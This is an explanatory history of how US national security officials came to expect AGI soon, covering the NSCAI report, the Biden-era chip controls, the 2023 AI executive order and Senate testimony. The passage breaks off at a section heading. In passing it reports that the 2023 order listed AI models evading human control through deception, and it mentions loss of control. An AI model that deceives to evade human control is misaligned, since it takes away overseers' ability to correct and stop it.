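# How the belief that AGI is near spread among US national security officials, 2023–2026

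## Before 2023: what AGI means, who makes security policy, and the commission that set the agenda

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of US security policy in the late 2010s, when Congress and the Pentagon began to see it as an area of competition with China. Officials then mostly thought of AI as a set of tools for tasks such as sorting drone footage, predicting engine failures and translating foreign documents. By late 2026, many officials expected machines to match people at nearly all mental work within years. The executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI since 29 September 2026.

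### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does a single task, such as playing chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines and were training computers for single tasks. AGI began as the name of a goal, and its users never agreed on a test for it. According to IBM, half the definitions that Google DeepMind researchers found in a 2023 survey of the literature were based on passing for human in conversation, consciousness, likeness to the brain and economically valuable work.

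Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in all or nearly all cognitive fields. "Super Intelligence", with capitals and a space, is the government's 2026 label for AI in general, so federal documents can apply it to systems that are not superintelligent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term *powerful AI* for systems that match or exceed leading experts in most fields and can work on their own for long periods. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

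A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and its most useful form is a median with a range. A median of 2035 means the forecaster thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive before 2035 as after it. A range of 2028 to 2060 around that median shows how unsure she is. She can put the chance of AGI by 2030 at only 20 percent and still want the government to prepare now. The *imminence belief* is therefore the belief that AGI will probably, or may well, arrive within about ten years, soon enough to change decisions today.

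Much of the case that AGI is near rests on *scaling laws*, measured patterns in which a model's error falls predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. In the best-known version, published in January 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error at predicting the next word was roughly proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power spent on training. Since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent. The law covers only prediction error. People who accept the measurements still disagree about which abilities come with a lower error and whether those abilities add up to AGI.

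Now suppose that two officials each tell a Senate committee that they expect "AGI by 2030".

One of them uses the definition that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, the commission meant systems that at least equal people in every kind of mental work and would "usurp the sharpest human minds", whatever the task. This official is therefore predicting a machine that outthinks the country's best physicists, generals and codebreakers.

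The other official uses a graded definition, like the one in *AGI Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. The memo, written in January 2025, forecast "the next level of AGI" for that year. It cites a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The lowest level, "emerging" AGI, is about as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks, and the DeepMind researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 there. The next level, "competent" AGI, is about as good as the median skilled adult. On this scale AGI already exists in a weak form, and "AGI by 2030" may mean software that does a typical office job passably.

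The same machines could make the second official right and the first wrong by 2030. The two would also want different things from the committee, because a machine that beats every expert might upset the military balance, while one that does passable office work is mainly a matter for labour policy and procurement. Some writers try to distinguish the two. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan*, for example, reserves AGI for systems that match or surpass experts in arbitrary domains and refers separately to "weaker forms of AGI". Officials rarely make such distinctions in public, so it is hard to use their forecasts without knowing which definition they had in mind.

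### Who makes security policy

The National Security Council (NSC) includes the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense and a few other departments. Its staff works in the White House under the national security adviser, drafts presidential directives and settles disputes between departments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, usually called the White House science office, advises the president on research and civilian technology. It has far fewer people than a department and does not control the departments' budgets.

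The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, buys and fields military technology and funds a good deal of research, some of it through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The 18 intelligence organisations, among them the CIA and the National Security Agency, answer in varying degrees to the director of national intelligence. They assess the AI that other countries are building and also want to use the technology themselves. The Commerce Department writes the export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and other countries.

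In Congress, the Armed Services committees of the House and Senate write the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy and creates new programmes. The Appropriations committees supply the money. The Intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, mostly in closed sessions. Other committees handle commerce, science and foreign affairs. Congress also sets up advisory commissions, which can hold hearings and publish reports but cannot order anyone to act.

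It therefore matters a great deal which of these people comes to expect AGI soon, because an NSC official can put a directive in front of the president within months, while a commissioner can only persuade others.

### Belief, speech and action

Three kinds of evidence, which often conflict, help show how widely officials came to believe that AGI was near. Interviews and surveys give some indication of what officials believe. Speeches, testimony and strategy documents record what they say. Orders, budgets and rules record what they do.

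What officials say about AGI can differ from what they believe, because they choose their words for an audience. Someone who privately expects AGI in five years may keep quiet because colleagues would dismiss the idea as science fiction, or because the supporting intelligence is secret. Someone who doubts it may still talk of a race because Congress tends to fund efforts described that way. Security scholars call one version of this *securitisation*: presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. A speaker can do this sincerely or tactically, using the same words. Silence is also hard to interpret. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not use the term AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), welcomed the omission because the term "lacks a clear definition". The omission shows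 which vocabulary the administration chose, but it is weak evidence of what the drafters expected to happen.

Officials' actions can differ from their words because action needs money, staff and legal authority. An action also seldom has only one possible motive. An official could support the October 2022 controls on chip sales to China because she expected AGI, or because she worried about Chinese weapons design and had no view on AGI.

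### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The most thorough official statement of Washington's views on AI before 2023 came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 through Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, its task was to recommend ways to advance AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". The mandate covered competitiveness, research funding, workforce, ethics, the risks of military use and "the future evolution of AI", so the commissioners were free to discuss AGI.

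Members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was his deputy. The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress recommendations as they went, some of which Congress wrote into law before the final report was finished. In the opening letter of NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), they cited AI surveillance and "swarming drones" as signs of a new security environment. They went on to ask for research money, faster adoption of AI at the Pentagon, a better workforce and American leadership in chips and 5G.

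The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). It ran to about 750 pages. The main recommendations were these:

- Non-defense spending on AI research should double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, close to what the government spends on biomedical research, as the commissioners put it in NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition*, the second part of the report. Peterson (2021), writing for the American Institute of Physics, noted that this went well beyond the targets in an AI law that Congress had only just enacted.
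- Washington should spend "perhaps $35 billion" to rebuild chip manufacturing at home. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that a single plant, 110 miles of water away from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. The aim was to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries.
- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025. The intelligence agencies should also try to automate many tasks fully by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.
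- A new Technology Competitiveness Council should sit in the White House. Defense One (2021) reported that the vice president would chair it and that the Pentagon would get its own steering committee on emerging technology.
- A Digital Service Academy, with accredited degrees, should train technologists for the civil service.

Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending. The commission's schedule implied $16 billion for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a data note from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts actual spending at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the target. The shortfall shows that a commission's urgency does not always become government policy.

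### AI as many applied tools

*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter of NSCAI's final report that explains the technology, describes AI as "a constellation of technologies" rather than a single machine or program. Congress had also defined AI broadly in the commission's legal mandate, using five overlapping clauses. A system could qualify by solving one task that requires "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", so the definition covers a phone's voice assistant as well as any future thinking machine.

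The chapter describes AI as a stack, with talent at the top, then data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. The commissioners wrote, "We have entered the age of deployed AI". They thought the fundamental question was no longer how the technology works but "what it can do for you", a phrase they took from a magazine article by Andrew Moore, a fellow commissioner.

They knew about large language models. They cited the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and admitted that five years earlier "few would have predicted the recent breakthroughs in natural language understanding." But they concluded that AI is hard to forecast. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) lists GPT-3 as an example in a table of current applications, together with vehicle maintenance, traffic lights and cameras that detect illness in livestock.

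This picture shaped what the commissioners thought winning would mean. The draft's introduction describes adoption as "a slog even after the science is settled" and says the advantage goes to whoever first turns AI developments into applications. Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy or a military *diffusion*, as distinct from its invention. A contest over diffusion has no end point, and the commissioners said so in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*: "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon."

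They feared cheap drones, AI-driven disinformation, cyber attacks and Chinese surveillance. In the draft's introduction, their worries about the AI systems themselves were that they were "narrow and brittle" and that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. The introduction does not mention *loss of control*, meaning AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or reverse.

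### What the commission wrote about AGI

AGI comes last in a list of research frontiers, after human-machine teaming, new learning methods, small efficient chips and commonsense reasoning. Its heading is "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". In both the draft and the final report, the passage begins "AI solutions to date have demonstrated narrow and deep competencies" and then says that these differ fundamentally from what people can do.

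In the January draft, the commissioners explained the difference by noting that humans learn without explicit supervision, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a large store of common sense. They wrote that some researchers use AGI to mean the "goal of extending AI beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". They described a debate between those who expect specific breakthroughs to produce human-like generality and those who expect the field to keep advancing AI along one or more dimensions of skill, but they took no side. More general AI, they wrote, would have "an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security", but breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still urged the country to study and pursue systems with more human-like capabilities as a long-term goal.

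The commission took AGI seriously enough to recommend working towards it, but did not treat it as urgent for decisions in 2021. The draft gives no probability or footnote for its forecast. For the statement that some companies were pursuing more general AI, it cites two online roundups of leading AGI firms. The passage does not discuss scaling, which later became the main argument for short timelines, and elsewhere the same chapter proposes methods that would *reduce* the need for vast amounts of data. AGI is not mentioned in any of the 16 chapter summaries in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, or in the letter from Schmidt and Work.

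Yet that same letter contains the sentence "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". The commissioners wanted a race, and wanted it funded, even though their own draft put AGI decades off. Later officials' talk of a race therefore cannot by itself prove that they had come to expect AGI soon, because Washington was already using such language.

### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in 2022

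There is no known 2022 survey of when Pentagon or intelligence officials expected AGI, so any estimate of their beliefs must rely on what they wrote and did. Both suggest that very few of them expected AGI soon. The commission had spent two years in hundreds of discussions with officials, soldiers, companies and academics, and near-term AGI was not part of the problem as defined in the resulting consensus. In 2022 the Pentagon merged its AI centre, its data office and its digital service into a single Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose job was to get usable data and existing software to the forces.

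A few people in national security had thought about advanced AI for years. Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm and had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where academics studied the risks of superintelligence. A consensus document doesn't reveal what he or any other commissioner privately expected, and more people in the agencies may have been thinking about advanced AI than the written record shows.

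For most security officials, the pressing problem was adopting AI that already existed. The commissioners had found that the government lagged behind the commercial state of the art in most kinds of AI, "including basic business automation". They blamed a shortage of skilled staff, purchasing rules that did not suit software, inadequate networks and badly kept data. Officials could work on any of these problems without forming a view on AGI.

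## The Biden White House, 2022 to January 2025

While the commissioners were finishing their report, a few people who already thought computing power would decide who led in AI took jobs in Joe Biden's White House. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser from January 2021 to January 2025. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview on ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology, he recalled creating a directorate for technology and national security "from whole cloth". Tarun Chhabra ran it and finished the term as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security.

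Jason Matheny, the former commissioner, held a senior White House post on the same subjects from March 2021. He left in the summer of 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute, after helping to prepare the first big decision but before Biden's officials announced it. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of cyber operations, joined the White House in 2021, held several posts there and ended as special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he named Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as members of the small group that shared his convictions about computing power. Early in Biden's term, most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and later Ukraine.

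### Why computing power looked strategic

Buchanan dates his conviction to between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws. He told ChinaTalk that the OpenAI paper of January 2020 "put real math behind the intuition" that more computing power would quickly produce better AI. He took GPT-3, which followed in May, as evidence that a company could get a more capable machine by spending heavily on computing power. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should stop worrying about who had the most data and pay attention to who had the most computing power.

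If computing power predicts how good a model will be, a government can slow a rival by limiting the rival's computing power. Algorithms, data and talent are harder to restrict, because researchers publish their algorithms, data is easy to copy, and China trains plenty of its own engineers. Advanced chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects, a few companies design them, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them, and nobody can make them without tools from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said that the race to build the best models depends on power, talent and chips, and that he thought America's advantage was in hardware.

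The argument for a military advantage assumes that small reductions in a model's prediction error bring large new abilities, which the scaling law in the 2020 paper does not show. Under that law, a country with a tenth of America's computing power would train a model whose error was only about 12 percent higher, since $10^{0.05} \approx 1.12$. The law does not measure whether that difference would matter in a war. GPT-3 made the assumption plausible, but it was still unproven in 2021, and Buchanan says he could not then prove his hypotheses to anyone.

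The advantage from a lead in chips also fades over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result each year. A country with a tenth of America's computing power could then match today's best American model in a little over three years, because $2^{3.3} \approx 10$. Buchanan accepts this. He says the best defense of the policy is that it "buys us time", and that a government that wastes the time gets "zero points".

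### The export controls of October 2022

Sullivan announced the change of doctrine in a speech on 16 September 2022. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* recounts that Washington had previously kept what he called a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors. NSCAI had recommended the same approach for chips. Sullivan said the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Chhabra later defended the change by pointing out that Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union a fixed two generations behind during the Cold War. He said that idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when no great rival was planning to fight America.

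The Commerce Department published the controls on 7 October. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their high-end AI chips to China, a restriction that, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, had partly come out at the start of September. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, went through the rest three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022):

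- A Chinese company could not get round the ban by designing its own top-end chip and having it made in Taiwan, because the rule covered foreign products made with American technology.
- Chinese factories could not buy American tools for making the most advanced logic and memory chips, or the components for building such tools themselves.
- Americans could not help to run those advanced production lines.
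- Another 28 Chinese organisations working on supercomputers, already on a Commerce Department restriction list, faced tighter limits.

Estevez said that the Commerce Department had not restricted older chips, including those in washing machines and airbags. He said the rule was "purely about national security" and mentioned sensors, radar, precision-guided weapons and the AI that Beijing was "already using to suppress their own population". The department's announcement similarly cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous systems and surveillance. These were current uses of AI or modest extensions of them, and officials did not justify the rule by forecasting AGI.

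Officials in the administration disagreed about how far and how fast to go with export controls. Buchanan's view was "always maximalist", and at one meeting a colleague told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory, but "what we're doing here is practice". He wanted American law to apply to foreign-made chipmaking tools, as it did to foreign-made chips. The White House chose instead to negotiate with the governments of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the tools. Sullivan had to consider retaliation, and he told ChinaTalk that his staff had studied the risk beforehand. He called the resulting policy a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies, so that Beijing would have less reason to retaliate by using its control over rare earths.

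Buchanan now thinks the administration made some mistakes in carrying out the chip controls. The 2022 rule defined a forbidden chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China versions of its chips with slower connections. In 2023 the Commerce Department switched to a measure that included performance per unit of chip area, and Buchanan wishes it had used that measure from the start. He would also have acted earlier to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

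### What the officials say they were thinking

Three of the people involved have explained their motives since leaving office, with differing emphases. Chhabra said that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022. He said the nuclear modelling and weapons design that officials mentioned in public were "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time". He added that such uses were real, but not on a scale that export controls would affect much.

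Buchanan more carefully separates the case for the controls from the belief that AGI is near. He told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and that officials justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking "before even considering really powerful AI systems". He is firmer still about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, which he calls a supply-chain policy that someone with no interest in AGI could support.

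Sullivan gave a simpler motive in a summer 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that the original idea was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use against America, and that language models then "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard".

These accounts can all be true. A staff member may have expected language models to transform war, while the adviser who approved the policy needed only to think that China's army should not have the best American chips. But the accounts matter to a disagreement about how much the policies depended on the belief that AGI was near. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a March 2025 essay, that export controls and similar policies "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI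 is nigh". Buchanan says they do not depend on that assumption at all.

Chhabra's admission makes the strongest form of Buchanan's position harder to defend. If very few of the chips would have gone into weapons design, weapons design alone cannot justify cutting off a whole country. But Marcus also goes too far. Sullivan and Chhabra both argue that Chinese technology companies have to serve the army and the security services, and that chips sold for ordinary business would therefore also support cyber operations and military planning. Their argument depends on AI being useful to an army, which most officials already believed in 2022, but not on AGI.

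All three men were also speaking in 2025, after events had seemed to prove early believers in computing power right. Buchanan began his account by saying that ideas he could not prove in 2021 "have come true". People who turn out to be right tend to remember having been surer than they were. By then Chhabra worked at Anthropic, which favours tight controls, and Buchanan advised the company, as he disclosed.

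Their statements from the time are therefore better evidence. Buchanan's 2020 article shows that he held his view of computing power before he took office. The controls also came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so public excitement about chatbots cannot have caused them. The evidence for Sullivan is weaker. He said that he took near-term powerful AI "very seriously when I was national security adviser", but he held that post for four years and did not say when he began to take it seriously. He did recall that demonstrations of language models early in his term made an impression on him.

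### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of its instructions to departments concerned matters such as hiring, privacy and discrimination. The part relevant to future capability used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The order required any company training a sufficiently large model to tell the government, explain how it protected the model from theft and hand over its safety test results.

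The order set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, or individual calculations, during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the $10^{26}$ threshold in $10^{26}/10^{20} = 10^6$ seconds, or about 12 days. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about five weeks.

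Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, its best model at the time, so the threshold was about five times higher. The reporting rule was written mainly for the next generation of models. It also depended on the scaling argument, because it used computing power as a stand-in for ability. A company can't test a model's abilities before training it, but it knows roughly how much computing power it will use.

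The order did not predict AGI, but it listed the dangerous abilities that officials had in mind, including helping amateurs make biological weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The last is a form of loss of control, a subject missing from the introduction to NSCAI's draft report less than three years earlier.

Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the order's purpose was to manage "tail risks", unlikely disasters that would affect everyone and that no company had enough reason to prevent. The companies had asked for help with biology, where the government knew more than they did. One chief executive estimated that complying took about one employee-day a year. Buchanan meant this as a defense of the order, but it also shows how little the order demanded of companies trying to build AGI.

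The administration put more effort into its own staff. Buchanan estimates that agencies hired over a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024, and the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models with the companies' consent. But he also says that officials could not use the new AI models on government computers, even on unclassified networks, during his entire time in the White House. The people writing the rules had to learn about the technology from demonstrations and company briefings, and at home.

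### The national security memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, a directive to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. It contains the administration's clearest formal statement about where the technology was going. The memorandum said that no one could predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress (better algorithms, more efficient chips, rising investment and larger data sets) showed little sign of weakening. It concluded that AI might continue to become more powerful and more general, but gave no date for AGI.

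They did, however, tell the AI Safety Institute to look for some of the abilities that most worry people who expect AGI. Its voluntary tests of new models were to cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could automate the development of other models with such abilities. Three and a half years before the president gave this instruction, NSCAI had regarded general AI as a distant research goal.

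Most of the memorandum was about using the technology. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that America led in building the best models but was "behind the curve" in applying them to national security, and that the memorandum was meant to make agencies move faster. The commissioners had made much the same complaint in 2021, but according to Buchanan, the kind of AI had since changed. He recalled a line in the memorandum's introduction about a paradigm shift *within* AI, from older specialised programs to large general models.

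Many people in the agencies did not see why the distinction mattered. Buchanan says the usual reply at the Pentagon or in the intelligence agencies was that they had used AI for years and had funded AI research in the 1980s. He wanted them to redesign their work around new models within weeks of release. He says some leaders "got it", among them Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and David Cohen at the CIA. Buchanan never worked in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, so this is a White House view of the agencies' resistance. He acknowledges that some of their caution was reasonable, because mistakes in that work can kill people.

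Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the presidential election. Buchanan said it gave the agencies "top cover and direction". He added, "And then we were all out by January."

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended the chip controls, which already covered China and more than 40 other countries, to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them at all. Most other countries faced a cap, widely reported as about 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. Companies and governments that met security conditions could buy more.

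The rule also restricted the export of certain model *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The restriction applied to unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure as in the 2023 order. Commerce was again using the amount of computation to identify models that might be dangerous before anyone knew exactly what they could do. The White House warned that powerful systems in the wrong hands could help to develop weapons of mass destruction and could aid cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

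This measure relied more on expectations about the future than the 2022 controls had. An administration that saw AI chips as ordinary high-end electronics would be unlikely to have rationed sales to friendly countries such as Switzerland and India. In The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), the podcast host said the Biden team had had "more forward-looking fear" about selling the chips around the world. His guest, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, said Trump's officials wanted to build a global market around American chips. The host's description fits the rule, but he was an outsider speaking fourteen months later. A desire to stop smuggling into China through third countries would also explain much of what the rule did.

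### Buchanan, Sullivan and the size of the response

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after Buchanan left the White House, *The New York Times* published his conversation with Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host, as "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein said that people from the laboratories and government had been telling him AGI would arrive in two or three years, and that he had come to believe them.

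Buchanan said that he did not love the term AGI but that extraordinarily capable systems deserving the name would probably arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". He was not sure that AI would quite meet that definition within four years, but he expected something like it, very broad and better than people in some fields. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* summarised his position as a belief that transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. That is a fair summary, though "transformative" is an easier standard to meet than his definition of AGI.

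He was surer about what was at stake. He said that reaching AGI or transformative AI would bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities", and he thought American security depended on staying ahead. As Marcus noted, the interview included few detailed scenarios showing what the leading country would gain or whether a six-month lead would last.

Klein's main objection was that the administration's actions did not match this forecast. He asked why the government had done so little if perhaps the most transformative technology in history was a few years away. Almost everything it asked of companies was voluntary; the exception was a requirement to share safety data. He wondered whether the policy debate was about anything more than the tone people used to discuss AI.

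Buchanan answered that his colleagues had been laying a foundation for something they did not expect to arrive during their time in office, and that the next administration would have to deal with it. He said chip controls were unusual because they were worth having early whatever happened, and that the AI Safety Institute would give Biden's successor a place to start. Beyond that, he recommended "intellectual humility". He thought it was consistent to say, based on the trend, that the technology was coming "pretty soon" without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

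Marcus took the remark about humility to mean that Buchanan was unsure when AGI would come, and praised him for it. Klein then wrote to Marcus and suggested that Buchanan meant he was unsure what to do. Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better, because Buchanan said in the same answer that the technology was coming soon.

The absence of drastic action does not show that the officials disbelieved their own forecast, though one could press Klein's objection that far. An official who sees even odds of AGI within five years has good reason to choose measures that would help whether or not AGI arrives by then, and to avoid those that would be disastrous if she is wrong. Sullivan described a similar approach to The Cognitive Revolution. He said he did not think powerful AI was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 "or even 2030", because very smart people disagreed, but he treated its early arrival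 as "distinctly possible" and planned accordingly.

That is enough to count as a belief that AGI was near, but Sullivan had not gone as far as Buchanan, who was already following signs that AI could improve the next generation of AI. Sullivan said he found it hard to grasp "recursive self improvement", in which each improved AI helps to build a better one. He found questions of human extinction or machine utopia too "imponderable" to focus on, and preferred to work on cyber attacks, biological weapons and lost jobs. He also wanted both to compete with China and to talk to it, and the administration began a dialogue with Beijing on the risks of AI.

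Buchanan's answer to Klein has a different weakness. The foundation Biden's team laid was useful only if the next government built on it, and much of it consisted of orders and rules that a new president could cancel. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. But in the summer of 2025 Sullivan said that the new administration had not discarded the 2024 memorandum.

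## May 2023 to June 2025: company heads, scientists and former employees testify to Congress

While Buchanan and his colleagues argued about computing power inside the White House, Congress was hearing public testimony about AI, often from people with a financial stake in it. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard most of this testimony. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. A House committee on competition with China took up the subject in June 2025. Several witnesses gave dates, but for different developments, and senators sometimes confused them.

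### May 2023: Altman and Marcus

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he asked for licences and safety tests for models above a certain level of ability. He gave no date for AGI in his opening statement or in his answers to the first senators. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks, not whole jobs.

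Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had not said what it was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but did not mention extinction.

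Only Marcus offered a number, saying that "we're not that close" to AGI and, when discussing its effect on work, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He argued that existing systems were unreliable, reasoned poorly and could not really plan. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. These failures were good evidence about the models of 2023 but could not show how quickly later models would improve, and Marcus did not explain how he arrived at 50 years. Though he thought AGI was distant, he wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI.

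Christina Montgomery of IBM said that AI was "just a tool" and that Congress should regulate particular uses of it, not the technology itself. Her approach works well for hiring or medical software but is harder to apply to a general model whose dangerous uses nobody has yet discovered.

### July 2023: what Amodei's two to three years meant

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that within two to three years AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). This was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive. He treated the danger of people losing control of autonomous systems as a separate, longer-term risk and put no date on it.

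Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, the ones that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that there was a "substantial risk" that models would supply all of them in two to three years if developers added no safeguards.

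He described the findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings. That was a sensible way to handle information about weapons, but it meant the subcommittee could not check the results or the trend. He did note that Jason Matheny, by then head of RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March.

Amodei said he expected fast progress because the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply effective computing power by between $2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.7$ and $5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$ each year. That is a factor of about 32 after two years at the lower rate, or 8,000 after three years at the higher rate.

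Under the 2020 scaling law, those increases would cut a model's prediction error by about 16 and 36 percent, since $32^{-0.05} \approx 0.84$ and $8000^{-0.05} \approx 0.64$. To predict when a model could guide someone through making a weapon, Amodei relied instead on Anthropic's judgement of how quickly models were improving at biology.

The other two witnesses did discuss human-level AI. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, said that he and other researchers had once thought it was decades or even centuries away. He now believed it "could be within a few years or decades", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, and he was most worried about the possibility that it was five years away. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, defined AGI as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension".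 He said many researchers saw it on the horizon, but he thought language models were only "a piece of the puzzle".

Later in the hearing, Blumenthal combined the witnesses' forecasts into one. "Superhuman AI. I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said, suggesting it was perhaps "just a couple of years away". But Bengio had explicitly allowed for decades, and Amodei's two to three years concerned biological misuse. Amodei distinguished the two again in his reply, saying that risks from truly autonomous models were further off than the biological ones but "might not be a whole lot more than that". Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) showed the same confusion, reporting that Amodei had warned that AI was "much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence", a forecast that does not appear in his written testimony.

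Amodei's two to three years ended in July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That supports Amodei's timing, although the judgement came from his own company. He was forecasting what models could do without safeguards, so the absence of a publicly confirmed large-scale biological attack using AI does not prove him wrong.

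### September 2024: the former insiders

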